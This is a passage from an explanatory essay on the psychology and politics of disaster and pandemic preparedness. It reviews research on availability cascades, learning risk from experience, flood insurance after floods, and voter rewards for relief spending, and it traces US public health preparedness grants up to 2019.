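All of these experiments questioned people individually, whereas in a real scare people listen to each other. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, described an "availability cascade", in which talk about a danger makes it seem more plausible, which produces more talk. They argue that some people join in because they take others' apparent alarm as evidence of danger, while others hide their doubts or exaggerate their worry to stay in good standing. Activists whom they call "availability entrepreneurs" try to start cascades.

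One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. In the late 1970s residents campaigned until the site became a national scandal, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic waste across the country. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents was much too weak to justify the reaction. Whether or not they were right, the law stayed in force after the scare ended. That might encourage people who want more spending on pandemics, since it suggests legislators can make lasting changes if they act before a cascade ends.

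A cascade can also lower perceived risk. Where people fit in by dismissing a disease, those who are worried keep quiet, and the danger comes to look smaller than most people there privately think it is. The theory therefore predicts large swings in perceived risk after a pandemic, possibly in opposite directions in different communities, but not which direction any one community will take. Most of the evidence comes from cases chosen because a cascade had happened, so it is hard to know how many vivid dangers never set one off.

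Kuran and Sunstein proposed shielding civil servants from surges of public demand and giving everyone easy access to a scientific database of risks. Both proposals mainly target overreaction. Officials shielded from public alarm would also find it harder to use that alarm to secure funding for a stockpile.

### Odds learned from experience

By 2000 the usual view was that people make too much of rare dangers. Most of the evidence on choices came from experiments in which researchers told people the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared choices made this way with choices made by people who had to find out the odds for themselves.

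In one experiment, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles for small sums of money. Half read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each click on a button showed one random result from the gamble behind it. They could click as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for money.

In one of the six problems, which resembles a decision about preparedness, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

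Small samples explain much of this. The students typically clicked about seven times per button, and an event with a 10% chance will not appear in seven clicks nearly half the time. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its true odds implied went on to gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it more often than that.

The same is true of pandemics over longer periods. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of occurring each year. A 30-year span then has a 55% chance (0.98^30) of containing none, a 33% chance of containing exactly one, and a 12% chance of containing more. People who rely only on 30 years of their own experience will in most cases conclude that the risk is zero, even though the observed yearly rate, averaged across all possible spans, is exactly 2%.

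After a pandemic, the error reverses and people overestimate the risk. Each student in the laboratory drew a separate sample, but everyone alive in 2020 had that same year in their sample. A 30-year-old who has seen one severe pandemic would estimate the risk at one in 30, or 3.3% a year, which is too high if the true risk is 2%. Without another pandemic, the estimate would take 20 years to fall to 2%. American pandemic funding began to disappear much sooner than that, so small samples cannot fully explain panic and neglect.

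Giving more weight to recent experience could make people discount COVID-19 sooner. Hertwig and colleagues had students click to sample outcomes before choosing, and found that the second half of each student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. People who judge risk by only the last ten years will abruptly stop taking COVID-19 into account around 2030. Children born since the emergency have no memory of it.

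Critics soon questioned whether the students had weighted anything wrongly. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had seen instead of the true odds. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, the standard account of risky choice, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. In their replication, 46 students also estimated the frequencies they had seen very accurately. On this view, students who never saw the rare loss judged soundly from incomplete information.

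The largest review partly supports both sides. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the biggest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when the samples were close to perfect. The gap was also smaller than in 2004. Hertwig and Wulff, in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, report it as 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe and 7 when both were risky. Publishing a base rate should help if missing data is the main problem, but it may do little if people discount rare events that they have properly sampled.

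Hertwig and Wulff also discuss why some bad experiences have lasting effects. A cat that has burned itself on a stove stays afraid because it avoids stoves and never finds out that most of them are cold. People can't avoid pandemic-free years, which come whether or not anybody has prepared, and each one is reassuring. Hertwig and Wulff expect people to be unusually alert for a time after being harmed and then to relax as safe experiences accumulate. They add that warnings carry more weight before a run of safe experiences than after one, which favours making the case for preparedness early.

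### Near misses

A near miss can reassure people even when they know the odds. In hurricane research, a near miss is a storm that could well have caused a disaster but by luck did not. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) ran two studies with imaginary storms, reported in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate before an approaching hurricane. The researchers told them the probability of damage, which varied between groups. Some participants also learned that they had come through similar storms unharmed, purely by chance, while others got no such history. This history made people less likely to evacuate. The first study found the same pattern in decisions about flood insurance, both among the general public and among people with a special interest in risk.

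Because the probability was stated, past luck should have made no difference. Outside the laboratory, when people have to estimate the probability themselves, past luck can be evidence about it. Suppose a household guesses that each storm has a 30% chance of wrecking its home, and is about as confident as if it had seen three wrecks in ten storms. After three more storms without damage, its estimate should fall to three in 13, or 23%. Some relaxation after a near miss is therefore reasonable, and it is a mistake only when it goes further than the evidence supports.

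Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* quotes work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. False alarms don't always make people complacent. Dillon cites a 1998 study of South Carolina, where people had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm struck North Carolina instead. That false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that summer.

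COVID-19 was a catastrophe for the world but a near miss for many of the people who caught it. An older person who recovered after a week in bed had escaped a real danger, but could easily conclude that it had been exaggerated. Someone whose father came off a ventilator after three weeks had a near miss that made the danger plain. Judging by the experiments, the first person will prepare less than before and the second will prepare more. Since most infections were mild, the first group is much larger.

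### Why availability does not predict lasting preparation

Availability bias by itself predicts that concern will surge while memories of a disaster are vivid. But preparedness has to be funded in the years after those memories fade, when the same bias lowers concern and quiet years and mild infections give people more reasons to feel safe. A vivid disaster leaves lasting protection only if people turn their concern into something that remains after the concern fades, such as a law, a habit or a finished factory. None of these experiments tested whether people do this.

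Most of the experiments also measured judgments or imaginary decisions, and even the students in Haifa were playing for cents. A laboratory session that ends the same day cannot show whether concern after a real disaster lasts six months or ten years. To find that out, researchers have had to track what people do after real disasters, for instance by counting flood insurance policies each year.

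## What people do after floods, attacks and crashes: the field evidence

American flood insurance lets researchers track how people react to a disaster for years afterwards. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so owners decide every year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. The government sets the price by zone and does not raise it after a flood, so a change in price does not explain any increase in purchases that follows.

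### A jump of 9%, gone in nine years

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched the number of all federal flood insurance policies in each community with floods bad enough for the president to declare a disaster. His main comparison covers 10,841 towns, cities and villages from 1990 to 2007. More than nine in ten of their counties had at least one such flood in that time, and the typical county had three. He compared each community's insurance with its own level in the year before a flood, after allowing for trends in its state. Given a place's geography, the year it floods is close to random, so a change in insurance after a flood is probably caused by the flood.

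Take-up, the share of people who buy or use a protection available to them, was flat in the years before a flood. It rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its old level a year later, then declined steadily. After nine years the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When the same community flooded again, take-up rose and fell again. Floods that caused more costly damage did not have a larger effect, so people do not seem to have been learning how much damage to expect.

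The 9% is a relative increase, and few people had insurance to begin with. *InsurAgent* (2025) cites a Congressional Budget Office report that the programme covers only 18% of properties in high-risk zones and 4% elsewhere. At those rates, a 9% rise adds fewer than two insured properties per hundred, even in high-risk zones, so most uninsured owners whose town had just flooded still did not buy insurance.

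Gallagher also looked at communities that did not flood but received the same local television news as one that did. Take-up there rose by 3.1% in the year of the flood, compared with 7.9% in flooded communities, and the effect lasted about six years. Television markets are large (the one around Minneapolis stretches more than 400 miles), so he could separate the effect of sharing the same news from the effect of living nearby. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference. After he controlled for television, living near a flood had little effect, except in places just outside the flooded counties.

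Stations in markets with a major flood broadcast more than three times as many flood stories as stations elsewhere. Yet viewers reacted no more strongly when the flooded county had a flood history like their own, even though that news should have been the most informative about their own risk. They seem to have treated the coverage more as a reminder of flooding than as information about their risk. The effect of social media may be more complicated. *Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take-Up* (Veigel, 2026) found that online activity had a modest effect on take-up, and that the direction of the effect depended on whether the activity came during or after a flood.

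### How old floods lose weight

Buying insurance after a flood can be sensible, because a flood is evidence about the risk. Gallagher therefore began with someone who makes full use of the historical record. If a community has flooded in *S* of the past *t* years, that person's estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is

(*S* + *α*) / (*t* + *α* + *β*).

This works much like the rule for pandemics, with a starting belief equivalent to having seen *α* years with a flood and *β* years without one. After decades of records, one more flood barely changes the estimated chance of a flood.

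To let old floods lose weight, Gallagher multiplied each year's observation by δ^*k*, where *k* is the number of years since and δ is a number that is normally below 1. The count of floods *S* becomes *S′*, the sum of the weights of the flood years. The count of years *t* becomes *t′*, the sum of the weights of all the years. The estimate is then

(*S′* + *α*) / (*t′* + *α* + *β*).

δ is the share of its weight that an observation keeps from one year to the next. If δ is 1, old floods count as much as recent ones. If it is 0.8, a flood ten years ago counts for about a tenth as much as one this year, and even an endless record carries only as much weight as five years counted in full. Because the effective record is then always short, a new flood always has a large effect, which soon wears off.

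Suppose two towns have the same 40-year record, with floods 5, 15, 25 and 35 years ago, and residents of both start from *α* = 1 and *β* = 9, which means a 10% chance of a flood each year. This year one town floods and the other does not, and neither floods again after that.

| Estimated yearly chance of a flood | Year of the flood | 3 years later | 9 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (δ = 1), flooded town | 11.8% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
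| Equal weights (δ = 1), dry town | 9.8% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Fading weights (δ = 0.8), flooded town | 15.8% | 11.3% | 7.9% |
| Fading weights (δ = 0.8), dry town | 9.1% | 7.9% | 7.0% |

If people weigh all past experience equally, those in the flooded town estimate the risk to be 20% higher than those in the dry town do, and the gap is the same nine years later. If they give older experience less weight, the gap starts at 73% and shrinks to 13% over those nine years.

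The 0.8 is only an illustration, but real take-up was closer to the lower half of the table. In Gallagher's simulations, equal weights generally produced too small a jump in take-up and too slow a decline. For every set of starting beliefs that fitted the data acceptably, the best fit had δ below 1. If people treated pandemics the same way, with δ at 0.8, COVID-19 would have lost about three quarters of its weight by 2026.

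The formula describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. People may forget old floods, or wrongly think them out of date. The availability heuristic would produce the same rise and fall without any calculation. Turnover is another possible explanation, since about 5.5% of a typical county's residents were new each year and newcomers may know nothing about earlier floods. At that rate, though, about 60% of the people who saw a flood would still live there nine years later, and if they had all kept their new insurance, more than half of the increase would have remained.

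Turnover can therefore explain the whole decline only if the people who stayed also ignored everything that happened before they arrived. Gallagher showed that a model of this kind can fit the data with no forgetting. His direct evidence on moving is mixed. Take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with many newcomers did not differ clearly from counties with few.

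Later studies also find that insurance purchases rise after a flood and then fall back, but they differ on how long the rise lasts. *Structural Nested Mean Models Under Parallel Trends Assumptions* (2022) applied a different statistical method to floods and insurance and reached broadly similar results. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, focused on places where flood insurance is voluntary. They found a 7% rise in insurance adoption in the year after a flood disaster, which disappeared after five years, and sooner in inland states. The rise was much larger if there had also been a flood the year before. Contreras et al. used insurance purchases to infer how long people remember floods, and found that this memory may be even shorter and varies widely between counties.

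### Insurance as a condition of aid

People may also buy insurance after a disaster because they have to. Households in high-risk areas that receive federal grants to repair flood damage must then carry flood insurance. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* (Kousky, 2016) measured the effect of this rule using flood insurance policies from every state on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts between 2001 and 2010.

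A hurricane in the previous year raised flood insurance take-up by 7.2%, and the effect had disappeared by three years after the storm. But when Kousky accounted for policies that the aid rules required, voluntary purchases had risen by only 1.5%. On those figures, roughly four fifths of the increase came from the requirement. The requirement could also explain the later fall without people forgetting the risk, because it lasts at least three years and people can then drop the policy.

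Gallagher calculated that 97% of policyholders nationwide buy flood insurance by choice, not because the law requires it. That figure doesn't show whether the extra policies in a town that has just flooded are voluntary. They are a small share of the total, so most of them could be compulsory even if nearly all other policies are voluntary.

Gallagher's television result is better evidence against this objection. Households in counties that stayed dry received no disaster grants for the flood and were not newly required to insure, yet their take-up rose by about 3% before falling back. The 7% rise that Choi and colleagues found in areas where insurance is voluntary is also hard to attribute to the aid rule. So some people do insure after floods without being required to, and the effect fades, but Gallagher's 9% probably overstates how many people in flooded towns changed their minds.

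New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 allows a comparison of compulsory and voluntary flood insurance purchases. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, compared the official flood zone with the strip of land around it. Before the storm, homeowners held about 78 policies for every 100 houses in neighbourhoods mostly inside the zone, and about 26 in the first 250 metres outside it. Sandy flooded about 30% of the buildings in that outer strip, and many of their owners may have thought they were safe.

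Insurance take-up jumped in both places. Inside the zone, the increase vanished after three years, when the insurance requirement for aid recipients lapsed. In the outer strip, where nobody had to insure, it persisted through 2021, the last year Petkov and Ortega analysed. They conclude that people in the outer strip had learned something new about their risk, while people inside the zone either already knew their risk or could not afford to stay insured.

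Price may explain part of this result, because owners outside the zone could buy much cheaper policies. Still, it is the best evidence in the flood research that one disaster can change behaviour for years without a rule requiring it. It also fits Bayesian updating, in which a person who knew little about the risk beforehand should change more than one who knew the record.

In Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*, Kousky draws on the rule's success to suggest that governments could use the interest that follows a disaster to introduce requirements that people would resist beforehand, though keeping households insured over time might be harder. Gallagher points to insurance contracts that last several years or renew automatically. Under either approach, coverage would no longer depend on a brief reaction to the disaster. Owners would not necessarily be better off, since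 most pay premiums 30–40% above the damage the programme expects.

### Company cash after hurricanes

Companies have finance departments, so one might expect them to judge risk more calmly than households do. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied American companies that were near a hurricane's disaster area but had not been hit. They looked at cash holdings, because companies keep cash partly as protection against a sudden loss.

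Companies that hurricanes narrowly missed increased their cash by 1.1 percentage points of total assets, or about $15 million on average, compared with companies farther away. The increase built up over a year and disappeared within 21 months. Managers also mentioned hurricane risk more often in their official filings while the extra cash was at its peak, and companies that mentioned it added about three times as much cash.

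The reaction was large for the danger involved. A company hit by a hurricane lost $14 million in market value on average, and a company in the neighbouring area had about a 6% chance of a major hit, so its expected loss was roughly $0.8 million. Comparing that with the $15 million in extra reserves overstates the mistake, because money in reserve has not been lost. But investors valued these companies' cash less after the storm, which suggests that they thought the extra reserves were wasteful.

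Dessaint and Matray argue that the managers were not learning. The frequency of American hurricanes has been steady since 1850, so one storm is almost no help in predicting the next. And if managers had raised an estimate that was too low, a single quiet year would have given them little reason to lower it again, so they should have held the extra cash for many years. This argument rules out learning by managers who remember the past fully, but not by managers who give past events less weight over time, as Gallagher proposes, although the weights would have to fade very fast. Another test supports salience as the explanation. American companies exposed to earthquakes raised their cash after violent earthquakes abroad, which gave them almost no information about their own risk.

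Companies reacted to the first and second nearby hurricanes but not to later ones. This looks like habituation, the weakening of a response to a danger that persists or recurs. Homeowners in Gallagher's data showed no such weakening, and Choi and colleagues found that a second flood soon after the first strengthened the response. A health ministry therefore cannot tell from this evidence whether a run of smaller outbreaks would keep people careful or make them less careful.

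### Driving after 11 September 2001

Fear can also push people towards a greater danger. In October 2001, the month after the attacks on New York and Washington, passenger traffic on American airlines was 20% lower than a year earlier, and in December it was still 12% lower. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, proposed that many people drove instead and that some died as a result. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where people do much of their long-distance driving, had been growing by 1% a year, but in the last three months of 2001 it was 5.2% higher than a year earlier. The growth stopped about 12 months after the attacks.

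Gigerenzer estimated the deaths by taking the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 and adding nine a month, because early 2001 had been slightly worse than usual. From October 2001 to September 2002 there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than that baseline, which he converted into 1,595 deaths. That is about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked flights. Afterwards the number of crashes went back to normal.

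Other researchers dispute the figure. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and estimated 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all. The monthly estimate gives about 980 deaths over three months, nearly three times the 336 that Gigerenzer's method gives for October to December. A critical comment on an earlier version of his work, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, objected that the design could not test his hypothesis. A simultaneous rise in national totals does not show that the people who died on the road would otherwise have flown.

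Gigerenzer warned that his number was an estimate and that he could not exclude other explanations, and his data give some reason to consider them. Total driving grew only about two percentage points more than normal, whereas fatal crashes were roughly 4% above the baseline. Unless the extra miles were unusually dangerous, distress or chance must account for part of the increase in crashes. Slower airport security may also have led some people to drive even though they were not afraid of flying.

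The duration of the effect is more certain than the number of deaths, because miles driven and fatal crashes both returned to normal after about a year. Spain recovered faster. After bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid commuter trains in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and road deaths did not rise. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain's weaker car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism could explain the difference.

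### An experience that lasts for decades

The effects of poor stock market returns last longer. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, used surveys of American household finances from 1960 to 2007 and matched each person with the stock market returns in every year of their life. People who had lived through poor returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Those who did own shares put less of their money into them. The comparison took account of age, household characteristics and survey year, so the result does not simply reflect older people's caution or a bad year for everyone.

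Recent years mattered most, but the weight people gave to each year declined slowly, roughly in a straight line from the latest year back to birth. On a straight line, a 50-year-old gives a crash 20 years ago about 60% of the weight of one last year. With the δ of 0.8 in the flood example, a flood 20 years ago would get less than 2% of the weight of one last year.

Even so, no single year has much effect on an investor's lifetime average. With the same straight-line weights, the latest year makes up 4% of the total for a 50-year-old and 10% for a 20-year-old. A long slump like that of the 1930s changes the average a good deal, especially for the young. If experience of disease works the same way, COVID-19 should have the largest lasting effect on people who were young in 2020, and the effect would have been smaller if the pandemic had ended within months.

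The contrast between floods and shares comes partly from what the researchers measured. Malmendier and Nagel studied people, who keep their experiences when they move. Gallagher counted flood insurance policies in a place, where new residents replace some of those who remember the flood, so caution can fade faster in a community than among its former residents.

Across these cases, reactions also lasted longer when keeping them up took little money or effort. A homeowner has to pay for flood insurance every year, and one missed payment ends the protection. Someone who has lost faith in the stock market can simply stay out of it, though this may cost a great deal in lost returns. Avoiding planes made every long journey slower, and Americans stopped avoiding them within about a year. The cheap policies outside New York's flood zone fit the pattern too.

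This explanation is tentative, because none of these studies varied the cost of a precaution while holding everything else constant. But it is discouraging for preparedness, because a stockpile or a surveillance network is much more like flood insurance than like staying out of the stock market. It has to be paid for every year, and in most years nothing happens. The places that SARS struck in 2003 allow a closer test, because the catastrophe there was a disease.

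### Showing thirty years of risk at once

If people ignore a danger because its yearly risk looks negligible, showing them the risk over a longer period might get them to take it seriously before a disaster happens. A 1% yearly chance of a flood amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99^30). Presenting the 30-year figure is a form of what psychologists call broad bracketing.

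*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments in which people's choices had real financial consequences. Participants chose between a small certain loss, which stood for an insurance premium, and a gamble with a low chance of a much larger loss. Some saw the chance of a loss in a single period, and others saw the cumulative chance over many periods.

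Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts by having participants make the decision repeatedly, with feedback on whether a loss had occurred. The longer time frame led more people to choose protection, and the effect did not change in size as they gained experience. There was good reason to expect it to fade, because people who choose repeatedly and see the results tend to rely on what has happened to them and disregard the odds they have read. A homeowner who read "26%" and then had five years without a flood, for example, might go back to ignoring the risk.

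The effect depended strongly on the size of the cumulative probability, but lengthening the period further added less and less, because people became less sensitive to the probability when the period was very long. This is partly sensible, since a 26% chance over 200 years is only about 0.15% a year, and hardly anyone plans that far ahead. The length of a mortgage or the expected life of a building is a more natural period.

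Repeated rounds in an experiment are a poor substitute for paying premiums for a decade from a budget that must also cover every other household bill. More protection is also not always the better choice. A leaflet that compares thirty years of flood risk with one year's premium makes insurance look cheaper than it is. A fair comparison would include thirty years of premiums.

The period people would naturally consider when judging pandemic risk depends on who is deciding. A 2% yearly risk comes to 45% over 30 years, which might seem high to a 35-year-old thinking about retirement, but only about 8% over a typical four-year term in office.

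## How voters and governments paid for preparedness before 2020

A term in office ends with an election, and research on natural disasters suggests that voters give little credit for preparing.

### Votes for relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in each county with its results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for hurricanes. They adjusted for national swings and compared each county with itself across elections, so that lasting differences between counties could not explain the result.

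Voters in counties that received more disaster relief in the three years before an election gave the president's party a larger share of the vote. An increase from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.8 percentage points, and nationally, relief spending came to about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term.

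Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Relief for whole communities, such as debris clearance, had no detectable effect. Voters may care less about when a benefit arrives than about whether they receive it personally. If so, disease surveillance may win few votes, because it gives everybody a little protection but pays nobody directly. The estimate for preparedness money paid to individuals was too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it.

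From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose with the damage a county suffered, but preparedness spending did not. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief grew partly because critics of the response to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on failures to help the victims.

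### Fifteen dollars for one

Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. They reached the figure in steps:

- Counties with 1% more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles had about 0.105% less disaster damage in the next cycle.
- National damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a reduction of 0.105% is worth $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
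- Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar within one cycle.
- Defences go on working in later cycles. With 4% interest and 6% wear a year, each cycle's benefit is worth about two thirds of the one before, and the whole series adds up to about $15.

The first step is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.02% to 0.19%, which puts the final figure anywhere from $3 to $27. The second step probably overstates the benefit. It applies the reduction to damage in every county, but about 65% of counties in any one cycle had no preparedness spending, so a 1% increase would have added nothing there. If the counties with spending suffered half the damage, the final figure would be nearer $8. Healy and Malhotra also point out that $15 is an average, and the next project a government funds may do less good than the ones it chose first.

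*The Preparedness Payoff* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024) puts the savings at $13 per dollar, but only $6 of that is damage and clean-up, the part comparable to the $15. The other $7 is wider economic savings, and the Chamber is a business lobby. Even $3 would make preparedness a good buy. But all these figures are for storms, floods and similar hazards, and nobody has a comparable estimate for pandemics.

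Later work has also disputed whether the voting pattern shows that voters are short-sighted. *Learning about Voter Rationality*, a theoretical paper (2023), explains how rational voters could react to events that no politician caused, because a disaster lets them see how well the government performs. By the same reasoning, voters learn a good deal from watching a relief effort and very little from a flood wall that no flood has tested. Politicians have the same reason to neglect preparedness whether voters are short-sighted or uninformed, but the remedy differs. Better information could change the minds of uninformed voters but would do little for voters who don't value the future.

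### Whether living through a disaster changes what people want

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, but between 1985 and 2010 the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. Survey respondents had to weigh the two options directly, whereas a voter choosing a president may never think about flood defences.

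Respondents whose households had been through a disaster in the past ten years gave no more to preparedness than anyone else. County records of damage and injuries did not predict their answers either, so faulty memory is unlikely to explain the result. People who thought a disaster was likely in their own county also gave no more. The most patient respondents gave about two percentage points more than the least patient.

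Because the survey pools disasters over ten years, it is better evidence against a lasting change in what people want than against a brief one. Flood insurance purchases, for example, rise for a few years after a flood and then fall back, and the survey could easily miss a surge of that length.

Information did increase support for preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino told a random third of the respondents that preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those respondents gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million average among people who weren't given this kind of information. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. Bechtel and Mannino think that people underestimate what preparation achieves and that suffering a disaster does not correct the mistake. But $5 million is a small increase given the size of the claimed savings,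 and they measured it immediately after people had read the claim.

### How attention turns into policy

In his classic 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology", the American economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who feel sure that a determined effort can solve it. Next they learn that a solution would require spending money or giving up things they enjoy. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and the issue then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

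Downs thought that agencies and programmes set up at the height of interest usually outlast it and go on doing some good. He expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority at any one time. COVID-19 hurt almost everyone, which might have been a reason to expect interest to last, but preparedness is for a future pandemic that is not yet hurting anyone.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some "focusing events" change policy and others don't. He defined these as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997) and *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he argued that such an event creates only an opportunity for policy change. For policy to change, the event has to attract official attention, and organised groups have to take up the issue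 with workable proposals that address the cause of the harm. Even a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned from the disaster, because legislators may pass a proposal that already existed.

American seismologists and engineers organised and used each large earthquake to argue for research and safer buildings. No equivalent group existed for hurricanes for much of the period Birkland studied, and Congress responded to them mainly with disaster relief. Having a proposal ready also helps. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

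### From the anthrax letters to 2019

American pandemic preparedness owes a great deal to the anthrax attack of autumn 2001. Shortly after the 11 September attacks, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. Advocates of preparedness already had proposals. According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19*, President Bill Clinton had reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and pushed for a stockpile and pandemic planning.

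The health department's biodefence budget rose from $294 million in 2001 to $2.9 billion in 2002, and soon afterwards to about $4 billion a year, according to the White House chart *HHS Biodefense Funding*. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a brief surge in which many of the country's roughly 2,000 laboratories bought equipment and hired staff. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had produced nothing similar. People stay more alert to an enemy who might strike again next week than to a virus that could emerge at any time.

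Congress also created a yearly grant, now called Public Health Emergency Preparedness, to help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. A separate grant, the Hospital Preparedness Program, helps hospitals prepare. The table shows both in 2019 dollars, adjusted using the consumer price index.

| Fiscal year | State and local grant, $ million in 2019 prices (prices of the time) | Hospital grant, $ million in 2019 prices (prices of the time) |
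|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,336 (940) | – |
| 2004 | – | 697 (515) |
| 2013 | 641 (584) | 364 (332) |
| 2014 | 661 (612) | – |
| 2016 | 693 (651) | 272 (255) |
| 2018 | 682 (670) | 269 (265) |
| 2019 | 675 (675) | 265 (265) |

The figures for 2002 and 2004 come from *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (Farberman, McKillop and colleagues, 2020), published by the advocacy group Trust for America's Health. The 2013 figures come from *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, by the federal health department (HHS), and the 2014 figure comes from the CDC's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement (PHEP) Program*. The 2016 figures come from HSToday. The latest state figures come from Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement* (2019), and the latest hospital figures come from HHS's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency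 Fund Operating Plan for 2019*. Some sources count awards to states and others count the sum Congress approved, so small changes between years mean little.

By 2019 the state and local grant had fallen 49% from its peak and the hospital grant 62%. Bio.News' *US public health and preparedness faces 'chronic underfunding'* reports very similar falls from a later Trust for America's Health study. Some decline was reasonable, since a laboratory does not need to buy the same equipment every year. But the decline also coincided with a 7% fall in full-time state public health posts between 2016 and 2019, according to Farberman and colleagues.

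The state grant's entire decline had happened by 2013, and its value then stayed roughly the same. An influenza scare and a pandemic during those first eleven years both brought in billions of dollars, but that money was separate from the grant.

### Why emergency money runs out

By the end of 2005 the avian influenza virus H5N1 had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, mostly in Asia. President George W. Bush, who had read a history of the 1918 pandemic that summer, asked Congress in November for $7.1 billion, and it approved about $6.1 billion in two emergency bills. In 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which reauthorised both grants (Congressional Research Service, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act*). One lasting result of the scare is the agency that the act set up to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies.

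In June 2009, during a pandemic, Congress approved another $7.65 billion. In December 2014 it added $5.4 billion for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, much of it for work abroad. In September 2016 it added $1.1 billion for Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects. The Ebola money was eight times the 2019 state and local grant.

All of these were emergency supplements, which are one-off laws outside the annual budget. Each year's negotiations over an ordinary programme start from last year's figure, but a supplement sets no starting point for the following year. Legislators like supplements in a crisis partly because emergency money is exempt from the usual limits on spending. A health department can use the money to buy masks or hire people on short contracts, but cannot safely create a permanent post with it.

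Outbreak responses depend on supplemental funding from Congress more than hurricane responses do. After a hurricane, the president can draw on a standing disaster fund under the Stafford Act. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. National Health Security* notes that the government did not invoke that act for the 2009 pandemic, Ebola or Zika, so it needed new money from Congress for most of its response. For Zika, the money came more than seven months after the president requested it. In the meantime, officials diverted unspent Ebola funds and about $44 million from the state preparedness grants to the Zika response, which weakened preparation for the next outbreak.

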